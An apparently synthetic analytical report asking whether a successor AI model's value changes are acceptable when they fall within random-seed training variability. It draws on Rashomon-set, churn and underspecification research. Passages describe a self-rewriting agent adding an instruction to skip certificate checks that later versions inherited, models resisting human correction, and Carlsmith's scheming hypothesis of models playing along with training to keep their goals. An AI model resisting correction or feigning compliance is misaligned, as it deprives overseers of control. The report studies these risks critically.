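# Whether falling within training-run variability should make a successor's value change acceptable

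## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

When developers replace one AI model with another, the new model may behave differently in ways nobody asked for. The variability rule is a proposal for deciding which of those differences to accept. If developers run the same training recipe twice and change only the random choices, they get two somewhat different models. Under the rule, a new model may differ from the old one by no more than two such models differ from each other. The rule has no single author. Its parts come from research on equally accurate models that disagree, measurements of the noise between training runs, and writing on AI systems that help build other AI systems.

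In this report, the predecessor is the model now in use, and the successor is the model built to replace it. A model's values are its stable tendencies, shown in its behaviour, to favour some outcomes or actions over others, such as how readily it lets a person correct it or how often it falls back on a stereotype. The term does not imply that the model has convictions or feelings.

### Why the question comes up

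AI models increasingly help to make their successors. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "led" is the second-highest grade on an automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, and covers work where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share was below 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, and that none of the work measured ran without people.

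Claude models estimated the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude graders assigned the levels. An outside panel might well have graded some tasks differently, but it would have had to disagree a great deal to erase a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

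Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end to the trend, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says this has not happened and may never happen. In a passage that The Decoder quoted, Anthropic also warned that flaws that are now rare could build on one another in such a process, becoming more common and less understood until people lost control.

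In one small experiment, a fault has already passed down a line of successors. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe work by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of rewriting. The researchers planted tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, and in response the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. A person can at least read and delete a written instruction, but a shift in what a model tends to favour is in its weights, where nobody can simply look it up.

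So someone has to compare the successor with the predecessor and decide which changes in values to accept. They may not have long. An independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The strictest standard would allow no change in values, but developers could not meet it even by retraining the predecessor with its original recipe.

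### What a training run leaves to chance

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run begins with random weights. A program then feeds the model batches of data in shuffled order and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a score for how far the model's outputs are from the targets. A random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and the number that starts the generator is called the random seed. Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order.

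Such accidents do not always average out. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models (gave already trained models further training) to reason in Greek, and for weeks they interpreted small differences in benchmark scores between recipes. Then they trained one configuration three times with the same data, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

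Those scores measure accuracy, not values, but part of what changed in their experiments looks more like a habit than a skill. On logic questions with the possible answers true, false and unknown, changing the seed cut one model's accuracy on the "true" items from 84.7% to 17.3% and left its accuracy on the other two classes unchanged. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the drop to a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown" when the model was unsure, rather than to a loss of ability.

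Two other studies measure something closer to values. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training meant to adjust how a model phrases its responses also raised a measure of stereotyped answers. The measure rose with all three seeds, but the increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points. Retesting one finished model shifted its score by only 0.013 points, so the difference between runs does not appear to be measurement noise, though the paper notes that three runs are too few for a stable estimate of the variation. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on identical data with three seeds differed in how strongly they showed human-like cognitive biases. The runs agreed on some biases, but on others certain seeds gave scores near zero while other seeds gave much higher ones. Scores on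 a standard knowledge test varied slightly less than the bias scores.

How much training runs differ by chance also depends on the model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more alike, then less alike, then slowly more alike again. Larger models went through the last stage faster, and the smaller ones never completed it. Predictions converged sooner for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. This result counts against treating run-to-run variation as a constant that can be measured once on a small model and applied to a large one, though it would be rash to infer a model's values from its next-word probabilities.

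### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose a bank trains two models to predict which of 100 applicants will repay a loan, and each model gets 90 right. The models are equally accurate, but if they make their mistakes on different applicants, they disagree about 20 people. Whether each of those 20 gets a loan then depends on which model the bank happened to install.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of one crime. Leo Breiman brought the name into statistics in 2001. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best model's loss (or a baseline model's). The set can be large. In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) cites a well-known dataset on criminal reoffending for which more than 1,000 decision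 trees come within 1% of the best achievable performance. Models in the set can also rely on different information to reach similar results. On a credit-scoring dataset that Parikh discusses, one type of model relied mainly on an external risk rating, while another with comparable accuracy relied on the share of available credit that applicants had already used.

For a language model, the loss leaves much more undetermined than a yes or no on a loan, including how the model behaves in situations the training data barely covered. Parikh cites earlier work by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that neural networks with similar scores on familiar data could behave very differently on unfamiliar data, and that the choice of seed alone could make a substantial difference.

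The variability rule uses only the models that one particular recipe produces when developers repeat it. This group is smaller than the Rashomon set, which contains every model with a low enough loss, including models that no ordinary training run would reach and models that someone could build on purpose to be both accurate and badly behaved. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) helps explain the restriction by sorting the choices that go into a model into three kinds. Developers make intentional choices for an effect they understand and conventional choices out of habit or convenience. The third kind is arbitrary, and the random seed is the standard example. Repeating a recipe with new seeds varies only the arbitrary choice, so nobody decided on the differences that result.

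### The rule in four steps

Put as a procedure, the rule runs as follows.

1. Choose a reference procedure, the training recipe whose repeated runs will supply the comparison.
2. Run it several times with different seeds and keep the runs that count as equally well trained. These models form the reference set.
3. Measure the values of every model in the reference set, and of the successor, with the same tests.
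4. Accept the successor if its result lies inside the spread of the reference set, meaning the extent to which the members differ from one another.

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a developer tests how readily its models accept human correction. A person interrupts a model during a task and tells it to stop or do something else, and the developer records whether it complies. Five reference runs accept correction in 86, 89, 91, 92 and 95% of test cases. Their mean is 90.6%, and their standard deviation, which measures scatter around the mean, is 3.4 percentage points. The predecessor is the run that scored 92%. The successor, which comes from a new process in which the predecessor did much of the work, scores 87%.

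The simplest version of the rule defines the spread as the range from the lowest run to the highest, here 86 to 95. The successor passes because 87 is within that range, although it accepts correction five points less often than the model it replaces. A successor at 84 would fail. One at 97 would also fail, even if the developer would welcome it, because this version limits change in both directions, regardless of which is better.

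The second step strongly affects the range. In the Greek experiment the three runs span 7.7 points. If the researchers had judged the run at 68.7 a failure, and so not equally well trained, the range would have shrunk to 0.2 points and almost any later model would have fallen outside it. The third step matters as much. All three runs reasoned in Greek when the question was in Greek, with no measurable difference between them, so on that measure the spread is zero and the simple rule would forbid any change. The variability of training therefore depends on the recipe, the standard of adequate training and the test.

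### Two readings of "within the spread"

People can mean two different things when they say that a successor falls within training variability, and the rule is only as sound as the inference from one meaning to the other.

On the statistical reading, the observed difference cannot be distinguished from retraining noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use their three runs this way. They call the scores that come from changing only the seed "the null against which every measured effect has to be read", and compare the exercise to measuring one object twice to learn the precision of the ruler. After measuring this noise, they kept only one of their claims that a choice of recipe affects accuracy, a comparison they had replicated across 15 separately trained models. In the invented example, a score of 87 is therefore no good evidence that the new process made the model less willing to accept correction,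 since the old process sometimes yields 86. The new process may still have lowered the score by an amount too small for this comparison to detect.

On the normative reading, the developer may accept the change because it is no larger than retraining noise. This is a claim about what people ought to accept, which measuring noise cannot establish. A machinist whose calliper is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre does not conclude that an error of that size is harmless in the part, because that depends on what the part is for. Similarly, a successor that scores 87 still resists correction in 13 cases out of 100, and whether 13 is too many depends on the consequences of resisting, not on the scores of the five reference runs.

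A defender of the rule needs a further premise to get from the statistical reading to the normative one, roughly that any model in the reference set would have been acceptable to deploy. The argument is fairly strong if this premise holds. If the developer would have released the run at 86 without complaint, had that seed come up first, it is hard to see how it could object to a successor at 87 based on this test. But a developer who would have refused the run at 86 has no reason to let that run set the lower limit of the acceptable range, so the argument fails without the premise. The main objections to the rule all concern this step: the reference training may be flawed in ways that all its runs share, someone may choose among the runs with a particular outcome in mind, and changes that each pass the test may add up over many generations.

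## The arguments for accepting a change that retraining could have produced

A defender of the variability rule must either show that every model in the reference set would have been acceptable or find an argument that does not need that premise. The argument from attribution is one attempt. It holds that if the difference is no larger than retraining noise, nobody has shown that the new process caused it. The argument from arbitrariness is based on the luck in the predecessor's own training, and the argument from prior approval is based on the developer's decision to use the recipe. In the invented example, the predecessor accepts correction in 92% of test cases, the successor in 87%, and the five reference runs in 86 to 95%.

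### Nothing shows that the new process did it

1. The successor differs from the predecessor by no more than reruns of the old recipe differ from one another.
2. A difference of that size is no evidence that the new process changed the model's values.
3. Developers should not reject a successor over a change unless they have evidence that the new process caused it.
4. So they should not reject this successor.

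Accepting a change that retraining could have produced guards against mistaking chance variation for a real effect, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos at first did with their Greek models. A developer who saw a correctability score fall from 92 to 87 might likewise conclude that the predecessor had built a less correctable successor, and then rebuild a process that had nothing wrong with it.

Premise 2 is a little too strong, though, because a score of 87 is some evidence, if weak, that the new process lowered the average score. Suppose the process either changes nothing or lowers the average by four points, and that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as the five reference runs. A score of 87 is then about 1.75 times as likely if the process lowered the average as if it changed nothing. A developer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance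 of a fall at about 64%.

The comparison is also consistent with much larger effects. With five runs compared against a single successor, a standard 95% interval for the effect of the new process runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 7. The developer therefore cannot tell whether the process changed the model's willingness to accept correction.

Premise 3 has a worse problem, because it treats two decisions as one. The first is whether to keep using the new process. The cause of the fall matters a great deal here, because the developer can run the process again if the seed was responsible, but needs to repair the process if the process itself was at fault. The second is whether to release this model, which resists correction equally often whatever the cause. "Not shown to have changed" is a finding about the process, so a developer can accept it and still refuse to release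 the model.

A defender might reply that it is unfair to hold the successor to a higher standard, because retraining the predecessor would have carried the same risk. That reply would be good if the developer's only alternative were to retrain the predecessor and deploy the result unchecked. Usually the developer can also keep the predecessor in service and train another successor.

Calling the differences between seeds "noise" also assumes that seed-specific details are not part of what researchers want to explain. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on studying how training produces behaviour, point out that researchers who study something across several seeds implicitly make this assumption. Their example is tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. One kind of method considers what would happen if someone reshuffled the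 data and trained again, while another holds the actual run fixed and examines how each piece of data affected that one model. Both are legitimate, but they answer different questions, and Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse them.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos were right to treat the seed as noise, since they were comparing recipes. But people who use a released model deal with one run, and its seed-specific traits are as real to them as any others.

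Averaging across runs can also hide clusters. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which models about to acquire an ability fall by chance into clusters that generalise differently. If the reference runs form two such clusters, a successor halfway between them lies within the range even though no reference run is close to it.

### The predecessor's values were partly luck

The argument from arbitrariness grants that the successor may really be different, and denies that the developer has any reason to mind.

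1. The predecessor's exact values depended partly on its seed. Another seed would have given an equally well-trained model with somewhat different values.
2. When chance decides between two outcomes, the fact that one of them came up is no reason to prefer it.
3. The successor's values are among those that another seed could have given.
4. So the developer has no reason to prefer the predecessor's values to the successor's.

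Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, G. A. Cohen (2000) describes identical twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each already knows the other's arguments and has answers to them. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their beliefs.

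Cohen's other example is his own choice, in 1961, of Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the world. Philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, mostly rejected it. Cohen had worked hard at Quine's arguments and found them inadequate, but he could not believe that the split between the two universities was an accident. Having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

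From such cases he argued that it is irrational to hold a belief over its rival when your grounds are no better than the other side's and only upbringing explains the difference, though he was not sure the argument was sound. It does not apply to every belief that depends on upbringing. Someone who grew up among people who think the earth is round can admit that a different childhood would have made them a flat-earther without doubting that the earth is round, because the grounds for a round earth are much better.

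One line of reply separates what caused a belief from what supports it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that Tom's baby is a boy because of a memory. The memory helps explain the belief and is also the person's grounds for it. So "you just believe that because" can introduce a good reason, and a causal explanation does not by itself discredit a belief. Boot, in a reply to Cohen also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, goes further and calls Cohen's argument fallacious.

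Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, takes a position in between, which is the most useful one here because it gives a test. In Vavova's main example, people watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell them that half the videos contained hidden cues that pushed viewers towards one reading of the data. Each participant now has a 50% chance of having misread the data and ought to become less confident. A participant can't justify staying confident by answering that pet therapy does work, so the cues must have been in someone else's video. The experimenter could have watched such a video too, but has no evidence of it and need not worry.

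Vavova holds that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. Vavova rejects the stricter demand that people first prove their own reliability, because hardly any belief could meet it.

With an AI model, the developer is in Cohen's position, having treated 92% as the standard, and the seed corresponds to Oxford. Unlike a hidden cue, a seed doesn't push towards error, but Vavova's reason for thinking that the real Cohen should have lost some confidence still applies. Cohen considered the two universities equally good, yet their students came to opposite conclusions, so somebody had to be wrong, and it could as easily have been him. The five reference runs are equally well trained, yet their rates of accepting correction range from 86% to 95%. If there is a right rate, most of them have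 missed it. The developer therefore has some reason to doubt that the predecessor hit it, unless the developer knows something that sets the predecessor apart, such as a hardware fault that spoiled the lower-scoring runs.

Even so, doubt about 92 doesn't support 87, which is equally a product of chance. The developer may also have reasons for ranking the two that don't depend on how either came about. If it wants models to accept correction, 92 is better than 87, just as the evidence for a round earth is better than the evidence for a flat one. Where two models are equally accurate, it may even have a duty to choose the better one. Premise 2 is true, but it rules out only one bad reason for preferring the predecessor, and the conclusion follows only if there are no good ones.

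Some good reasons for keeping a value arise only after chance has produced it. The side of the road a country drives on is arbitrary, but drivers still may not switch. By the time a successor is ready, users have learned what to expect from the predecessor, engineers have built safeguards around its habits, and months of use have shown where it goes wrong.

In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes what seems the sensible response to the remaining doubt. In grey cases, learning that an accidental influence shaped a belief is worrying and gives a reason to investigate, but does not justify giving up the belief. A developer who finds a nine-point change in how often its model accepts correction after training with a new seed has learned that its recipe does not determine that rate, and that it should decide what rate it wants.

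### Whether the worry carries over from beliefs to values

Much of the worry about accidental origins is that the resulting beliefs may be false. It is less clear whether a preference can go wrong in a similar way. Cohen remarks that it is easier to accept the past's influence on our feelings than its more unsettling influence on our beliefs.

*The problem with suspiciously formed desires* (Pigliucci, 2013) reports a talk in which the philosopher Adam Elga argued that a suspicious source is never enough reason by itself to revise a preference. He gave only three good grounds for revision: learning that the preference depends on a false claim, that it is not what you really prefer, or that it conflicts with something you care about more. Suspicious sources worry us because these grounds often accompany them. If you discover that an assassin has implanted in you a desire to drink a glass of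 water, you should not drink it, because the assassin's involvement suggests that the water is poisoned.

Learning that a seed helped to set the predecessor's score at 92% supplies none of Elga's grounds, so the developer may go on preferring the predecessor. But the assassin is relevant to the successor. A five-point fall gives the same score whether it came from the seed or from a fault in the predecessor. A fault, however, gives reason to worry about everything the test did not measure, while a seed has no purpose and no particular direction. The variability rule compares only the scores, so it treats both falls alike.

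In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter is more willing than Elga to let a desire's origins count against it. Schechter's examples include learning that a hypnotist caused one's wish to dance like a chicken, or that clever marketing caused one's preference for a brand. According to Schechter, learning the origins of a state of mind undermines it when there is no plausible explanation left of how it could be fitting, or roughly correct. A headache cannot be correct or incorrect, so learning its origins cannot undermine it. Schechter notes that people resist the idea most for musical taste, for instance when someone learns that they like jazz because they wanted to be different as a teenager.

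If values can be fitting in this sense, much of the predecessor's willingness to accept correction is still well founded. Its developer trained it to accept correction and checked that it did, which explains well enough why it does so around 90% of the time. The seed explains only the last few percentage points. Cohen similarly observed that the twins' upbringing explains only where they differ, and that what they have in common may rest entirely on good evidence.

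Other traits have no correct level, such as whether a model tends to open an explanation with an example or a definition. The argument from arbitrariness works for these traits, since only familiarity favours the predecessor's habit. But they are also the traits that matter least, which limits the rule's usefulness. Where a trait does have better and worse levels, the developer can judge the successor by those without knowing what another seed would have produced.

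### When roughly the same values are good enough

None of this requires a successor to match its predecessor exactly. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives a good example of tolerance for approximate values. It examines whether an AI model with long-term goals of its own might behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. Carlsmith doubts that the model's goals would stop changing once it began doing this, as the strict version of the hypothesis assumes. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain after every brick. The altruist would probably come to really love stacking bricks well.

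On the looser version, the model's goals keep changing, but so little that playing along with training is still worthwhile. Carlsmith sees two ways this could happen. The model might not mind the changes, much as people are fairly relaxed about the small shifts in their values that come with new books and friendships. Or it might mind them, but not enough to stop playing along. For example, a model that wants paperclips loses something if training makes it want blue paperclips, since it will have to spend resources on paint, but it will still make paperclips.

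In the paperclip case, whether the change is tolerable depends on how much the original goal loses by it, not on the range of goals that training might have produced. Carlsmith also describes a complication, which he credits to Katja Grace, that shows how far these two measures can diverge. If a wide variety of goals would all lead a model to play along with training, training won't favour one over another, and a model that wants paperclips could drift into one that wants staples. The two would do equally well in training, and two runs of the same recipe might differ in just this way, even though the change would be a total loss to someone who wanted paperclips.

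A developer can reason about its own aims in the same way. A five-point fall in acceptance of correction may do almost no harm in a model that drafts letters but far too much in one that administers a hospital's computers, even though both models would be equally far inside the reference range.

### Whoever approved the recipe approved its results

The argument from prior approval appeals to consistency.

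1. The developer approved the reference procedure before it knew what any seed would give.
2. Whoever knowingly approves a procedure approves every result that it can give.
3. The reference procedure could have given a model with the successor's values.
4. So the developer has already approved those values, and cannot consistently reject the successor for having them.

The argument is hard to answer if the developer really would have released the run at 86. Objecting to 87 then looks like attachment to whichever model came first.

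Premise 2 holds for some procedures. Nobody deserves to win a fair lottery, so whoever wins it wins fairly. A criminal trial is different, as John Rawls pointed out, because there is a right verdict before the trial begins, and a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. Training is more like a trial, because developers have some idea of how they want a model to behave, and a training recipe is an imperfect way to produce that behavior.

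Suppose a developer runs a recipe 20 times and all 20 models reach about the same loss. Nineteen of them accept correction in 86 to 95% of cases, and the twentieth in 40%. The developer knows that about one run in 20 turns out like this, but approves the recipe anyway because it tests every model and discards the bad ones, so a bad run costs it only some money. It has approved training followed by a test. If its approval covered everything that training alone can produce, the reference range would run from 40 to 95%, and the developer would have to accept a successor that resisted correction half the time. It can restore the range of 86 to 95% by leaving the bad run out of the reference set, but then the lower limit depends on the test.

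Even when there is no test, someone can approve a process without approving all its results. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one-in-20 risk of nerve damage has accepted that risk, but has not agreed to put up with damage that the surgeon foresees and can still prevent. A developer with a finished successor is in the surgeon's position, since it knows the successor's score before release and can train another model.

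The likelihood of each result within the range also matters. The five reference runs average 90.6%, so a new process that gave 87% every time would stay within the range but do worse on average than the recipe the developer approved.

The predecessor has also passed tests, which an arbitrary run of the recipe has not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would produce models that often resist correction in use. If the tests catch 45 of these, the other five behave well until release, and no good model is rejected, then 955 models pass and five of them, or about 0.5%, are bad. A model straight from training has a 5% chance of being bad, about ten times as high. The fact that the recipe could have produced a model is therefore much weaker support for accepting it than the predecessor has from its test results and its record in use.

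The developer can and should test the successor too, but how reassuring a pass is depends on how often the new process goes wrong. If it also goes wrong in one run out of 20, and the tests work as well on its models, then a successor that passes has the same 0.5% chance of being bad. If it goes wrong half the time, the same tests leave a chance of about 9%, because out of 1,000 runs, 50 bad models would pass along with 500 good ones. The developer cannot tell from a score of 87 which kind of process it has. To find out, it would have to run the process repeatedly and examine the results, or understand the process well enough to predict them. It would also need tests that do not take the reference runs as their model of good behaviour, since tests based on those runs would miss any shared bias.

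Once the developer has tested the successor in this way, the justification for accepting it is that it met the requirement and that there is evidence the tests can be trusted on models of its kind. If the requirement is to accept correction in at least 85% of cases, the successor passes at 87%. A successor at 97% would also pass, though the simplest version of the variability rule would reject it. If the requirement is 90%, the successor at 87% fails, and so do two of the five reference runs.

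## How models with equal loss differ in their values

A run qualifies for the reference set based on its loss, but models with nearly the same loss may respond quite differently to correction. The size of this difference depends on what the loss measures.

### Defining the set of equally good models

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, consider models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Let R(h) be the error rate of a model h on the training data, and let h₀ be the baseline model, which has the lowest error rate of its kind. The developer chooses a margin ε (epsilon), for instance one percentage point. With the error rate as the loss, the Rashomon set around the baseline is then

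S = { h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement within this set in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because it combines the conflicts from all the models.

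Their illustration has 100 data points in four groups of 25, arranged so that no model of the permitted kind can get all four groups right. Four models tie for best, each with an error rate of 25% because it gets a different group wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because, for every point, at least one of the other three models disagrees with the baseline. In a real dataset on criminal reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on more than 17% of the people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

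A low error rate limits discrepancy, which can be no larger than 2R(h₀) + ε. When a question has only two possible answers, two models can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The four tied models reach this limit with a discrepancy of 50%, twice their 25% error rate. The two loan models described earlier also reach it, with a discrepancy of 20%, twice their 10% error rate.

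When every case has a right answer, as the proof assumes, two models that are each right 99% of the time can differ in at most 2% of cases. This limit would support the variability rule if it applied to values, but training data may not establish a right answer for every case. If the data contains no example of a person interrupting a model mid-task, two models can respond differently to every such interruption without changing either model's loss.

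Marx and colleagues compute ambiguity and discrepancy exactly by searching through all the linear models in the set, which nobody can do for a language model. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses a second definition of the set, from Long and colleagues, that needs only repeated training. The developer runs a randomised training procedure m times and keeps the models whose loss is at or below a cut-off. These models form the empirical Rashomon set. This set has no baseline model, so its ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least two of its models disagree.

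The variability rule's reference set is an empirical Rashomon set, meaning a sample of the models with near-equal loss, so it can miss rare results of the developer's own training recipe. Marx and colleagues warn that counting conflicts in a sample of models may understate the disagreement in the full set.

They recommend choosing ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in use, because small differences in training error are a poor guide to which model that is. This is a good reason to treat all the models in the set as candidates for the most accurate, but not to assume that they behave alike in other respects or that all of them behave acceptably.

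### Predictive churn, the closest precedent

Watson-Daniels and colleagues come closest in this literature to the variability rule, because they compare the changes an update causes with the disagreement among equally good models. They measure change by predictive churn, the share of cases on which the models before and after the update give different predictions. The same change in overall score can come with very different amounts of churn. If a model with 90% accuracy is replaced by one with 91%, the two may differ on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%.

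The same arithmetic applies to the invented example, in which the predecessor resists correction in 8 cases out of 100 and the successor in 13. If the 13 include the 8, the models differ in 5 cases. If the two groups do not overlap, the models differ in 21 cases, and the successor resists in 13 where the predecessor complies. The simple version of the variability rule treats these two possible successors alike.

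Watson-Daniels and colleagues also give a bound on expected churn. Suppose one model is within ε of the best model for the old training data, and another is within ε of the best model for the new data. Then

expected smooth churn ≤ β√(πn)/γ + 2ε

Here n is the number of training examples. β (beta) describes how stable the training is. Swapping one training example for another changes the model's score on any input by at most β. γ (gamma) comes from a smoothed error count, in which a correct answer given with little confidence counts as partly wrong. The 2ε appears because each model may be up to ε away from its own baseline.

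With 10,000 training examples, a β of 1 in 10,000, a γ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 0.20. If β is ten times larger, the bound rises to about 1.8, which is uninformative because smooth churn cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when training is very stable.

The other assumptions fit AI succession badly. The order of the training examples must make no difference, but a new seed also changes that order. The old and new datasets must be independent samples from the same source, but they are not independent when the predecessor writes or selects some of the successor's training data, and in that case the dependence is the developer's main worry. The update must also not remove any inputs the model uses, which is less of a problem for language models.

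Even where the assumptions hold, the bound limits only the difference in loss between two models, not the share of predictions that change. The formula defines smooth churn as one model's average loss minus the other's, so two models that make the same number of mistakes about different people can have a smooth churn of zero, however often they disagree. Watson-Daniels and colleagues separately bound the share of predictions that change between a baseline and the other models in its Rashomon set. Their limit, 2R(h₀) + ε, is the same as the one Marx and colleagues found.

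They also prove that replacing the current model with another run of the same procedure leaves the expected churn unchanged. This result resembles the argument from arbitrariness and has a similar weakness, since it holds only for runs that nobody has examined yet. Once a developer has tested two runs, it may well know which one is closer to the model it wants.

Their experiments used three datasets to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), whether a customer will default (Credit), and whether a lender grants a loan (HMDA). For each dataset, they trained small neural networks with different seeds and measured the ambiguity. They then simulated a large update, in which the training data grew from a random half of the dataset to all of it, and a small one, in which it grew from 95% to all of it. The table gives their results for a standard network, in per cent. The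 last two columns show the percentage of changed predictions that were for cases on which networks with different seeds already disagreed.

| Dataset | Ambiguity across seeds | Churn, large update | Churn, small update | Overlap, large update | Overlap, small update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 58 | 73 |
| Credit | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 47 | 85 |
| HMDA | 2.1 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 68 | 78 |

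Watson-Daniels and colleagues conclude that ambiguity tends to be somewhat larger than churn and helps to predict it. The table supports this for small updates, but for large updates it does so only on Credit. On HMDA, churn was twice the ambiguity. The comparison also favours ambiguity because ambiguity pools the disagreements among several runs, while churn compares just two models. A developer applying the variability rule to individual decisions would do better to compare churn with the disagreement between pairs of runs.

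The large update on Credit changed 5.0% of predictions, against an ambiguity of 5.3%, so it would pass a rule based only on the amount of change. Yet more than half of the changed predictions were for customers who had received the same prediction under every seed. A successor's values could likewise shift by an amount typical of retraining, but in situations where retraining would have changed nothing.

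Watson-Daniels and colleagues want developers to anticipate and reduce churn, and they do not use the comparison to excuse it. They say the patients and borrowers who get inconsistent predictions deserve further analysis. Marx and colleagues think that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result. Under the variability rule, disagreement among equally good models is a reason to stop examining a decision, but both groups of researchers think it calls for closer examination.

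### Low loss, different behaviour

Researchers who ran ordinary recipes many times have provided the best evidence against one possible defense of the rule, that a recipe's actual runs are a much narrower group than all the models with a low loss and may differ very little in practice.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is set aside for testing. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds, then stress-tested them with inputs designed to check for a particular kind of behaviour. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily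 pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

Their language experiments are more directly relevant to values. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they checked whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". All 100 models did about equally well at the similarity task, scoring from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender far more than others.

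On a second task, which was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5%, while the corresponding correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found correlations of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model. A developer could not have avoided the stereotyped models by choosing the most accurate ones, because accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related.

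McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an even wider gap in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2%. The standard test could not distinguish models that used word order from models that mostly checked whether the two sentences shared the same words.

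Later work suggests that these runs fall into two groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs that used grammar and runs that matched words lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. The seed determined which basin a run reached, and the loss was about equally low in both.

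Both of these studies look at how models read sentences. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) looks at what agents pursue. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train agents to find a yellow line in a small maze. They then replaced the yellow line with a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour, so that an agent could follow either the colour or the shape it had learned.

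The researchers trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned to look for yellow. When the researchers made the line green, many agents went for the line while others still chose the gem, and most were as skilled as before. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light. Some agents seem to have learned to find the line mainly through the red part of the image and others through the green. This made no difference during training, because a yellow line shows up equally well in both.

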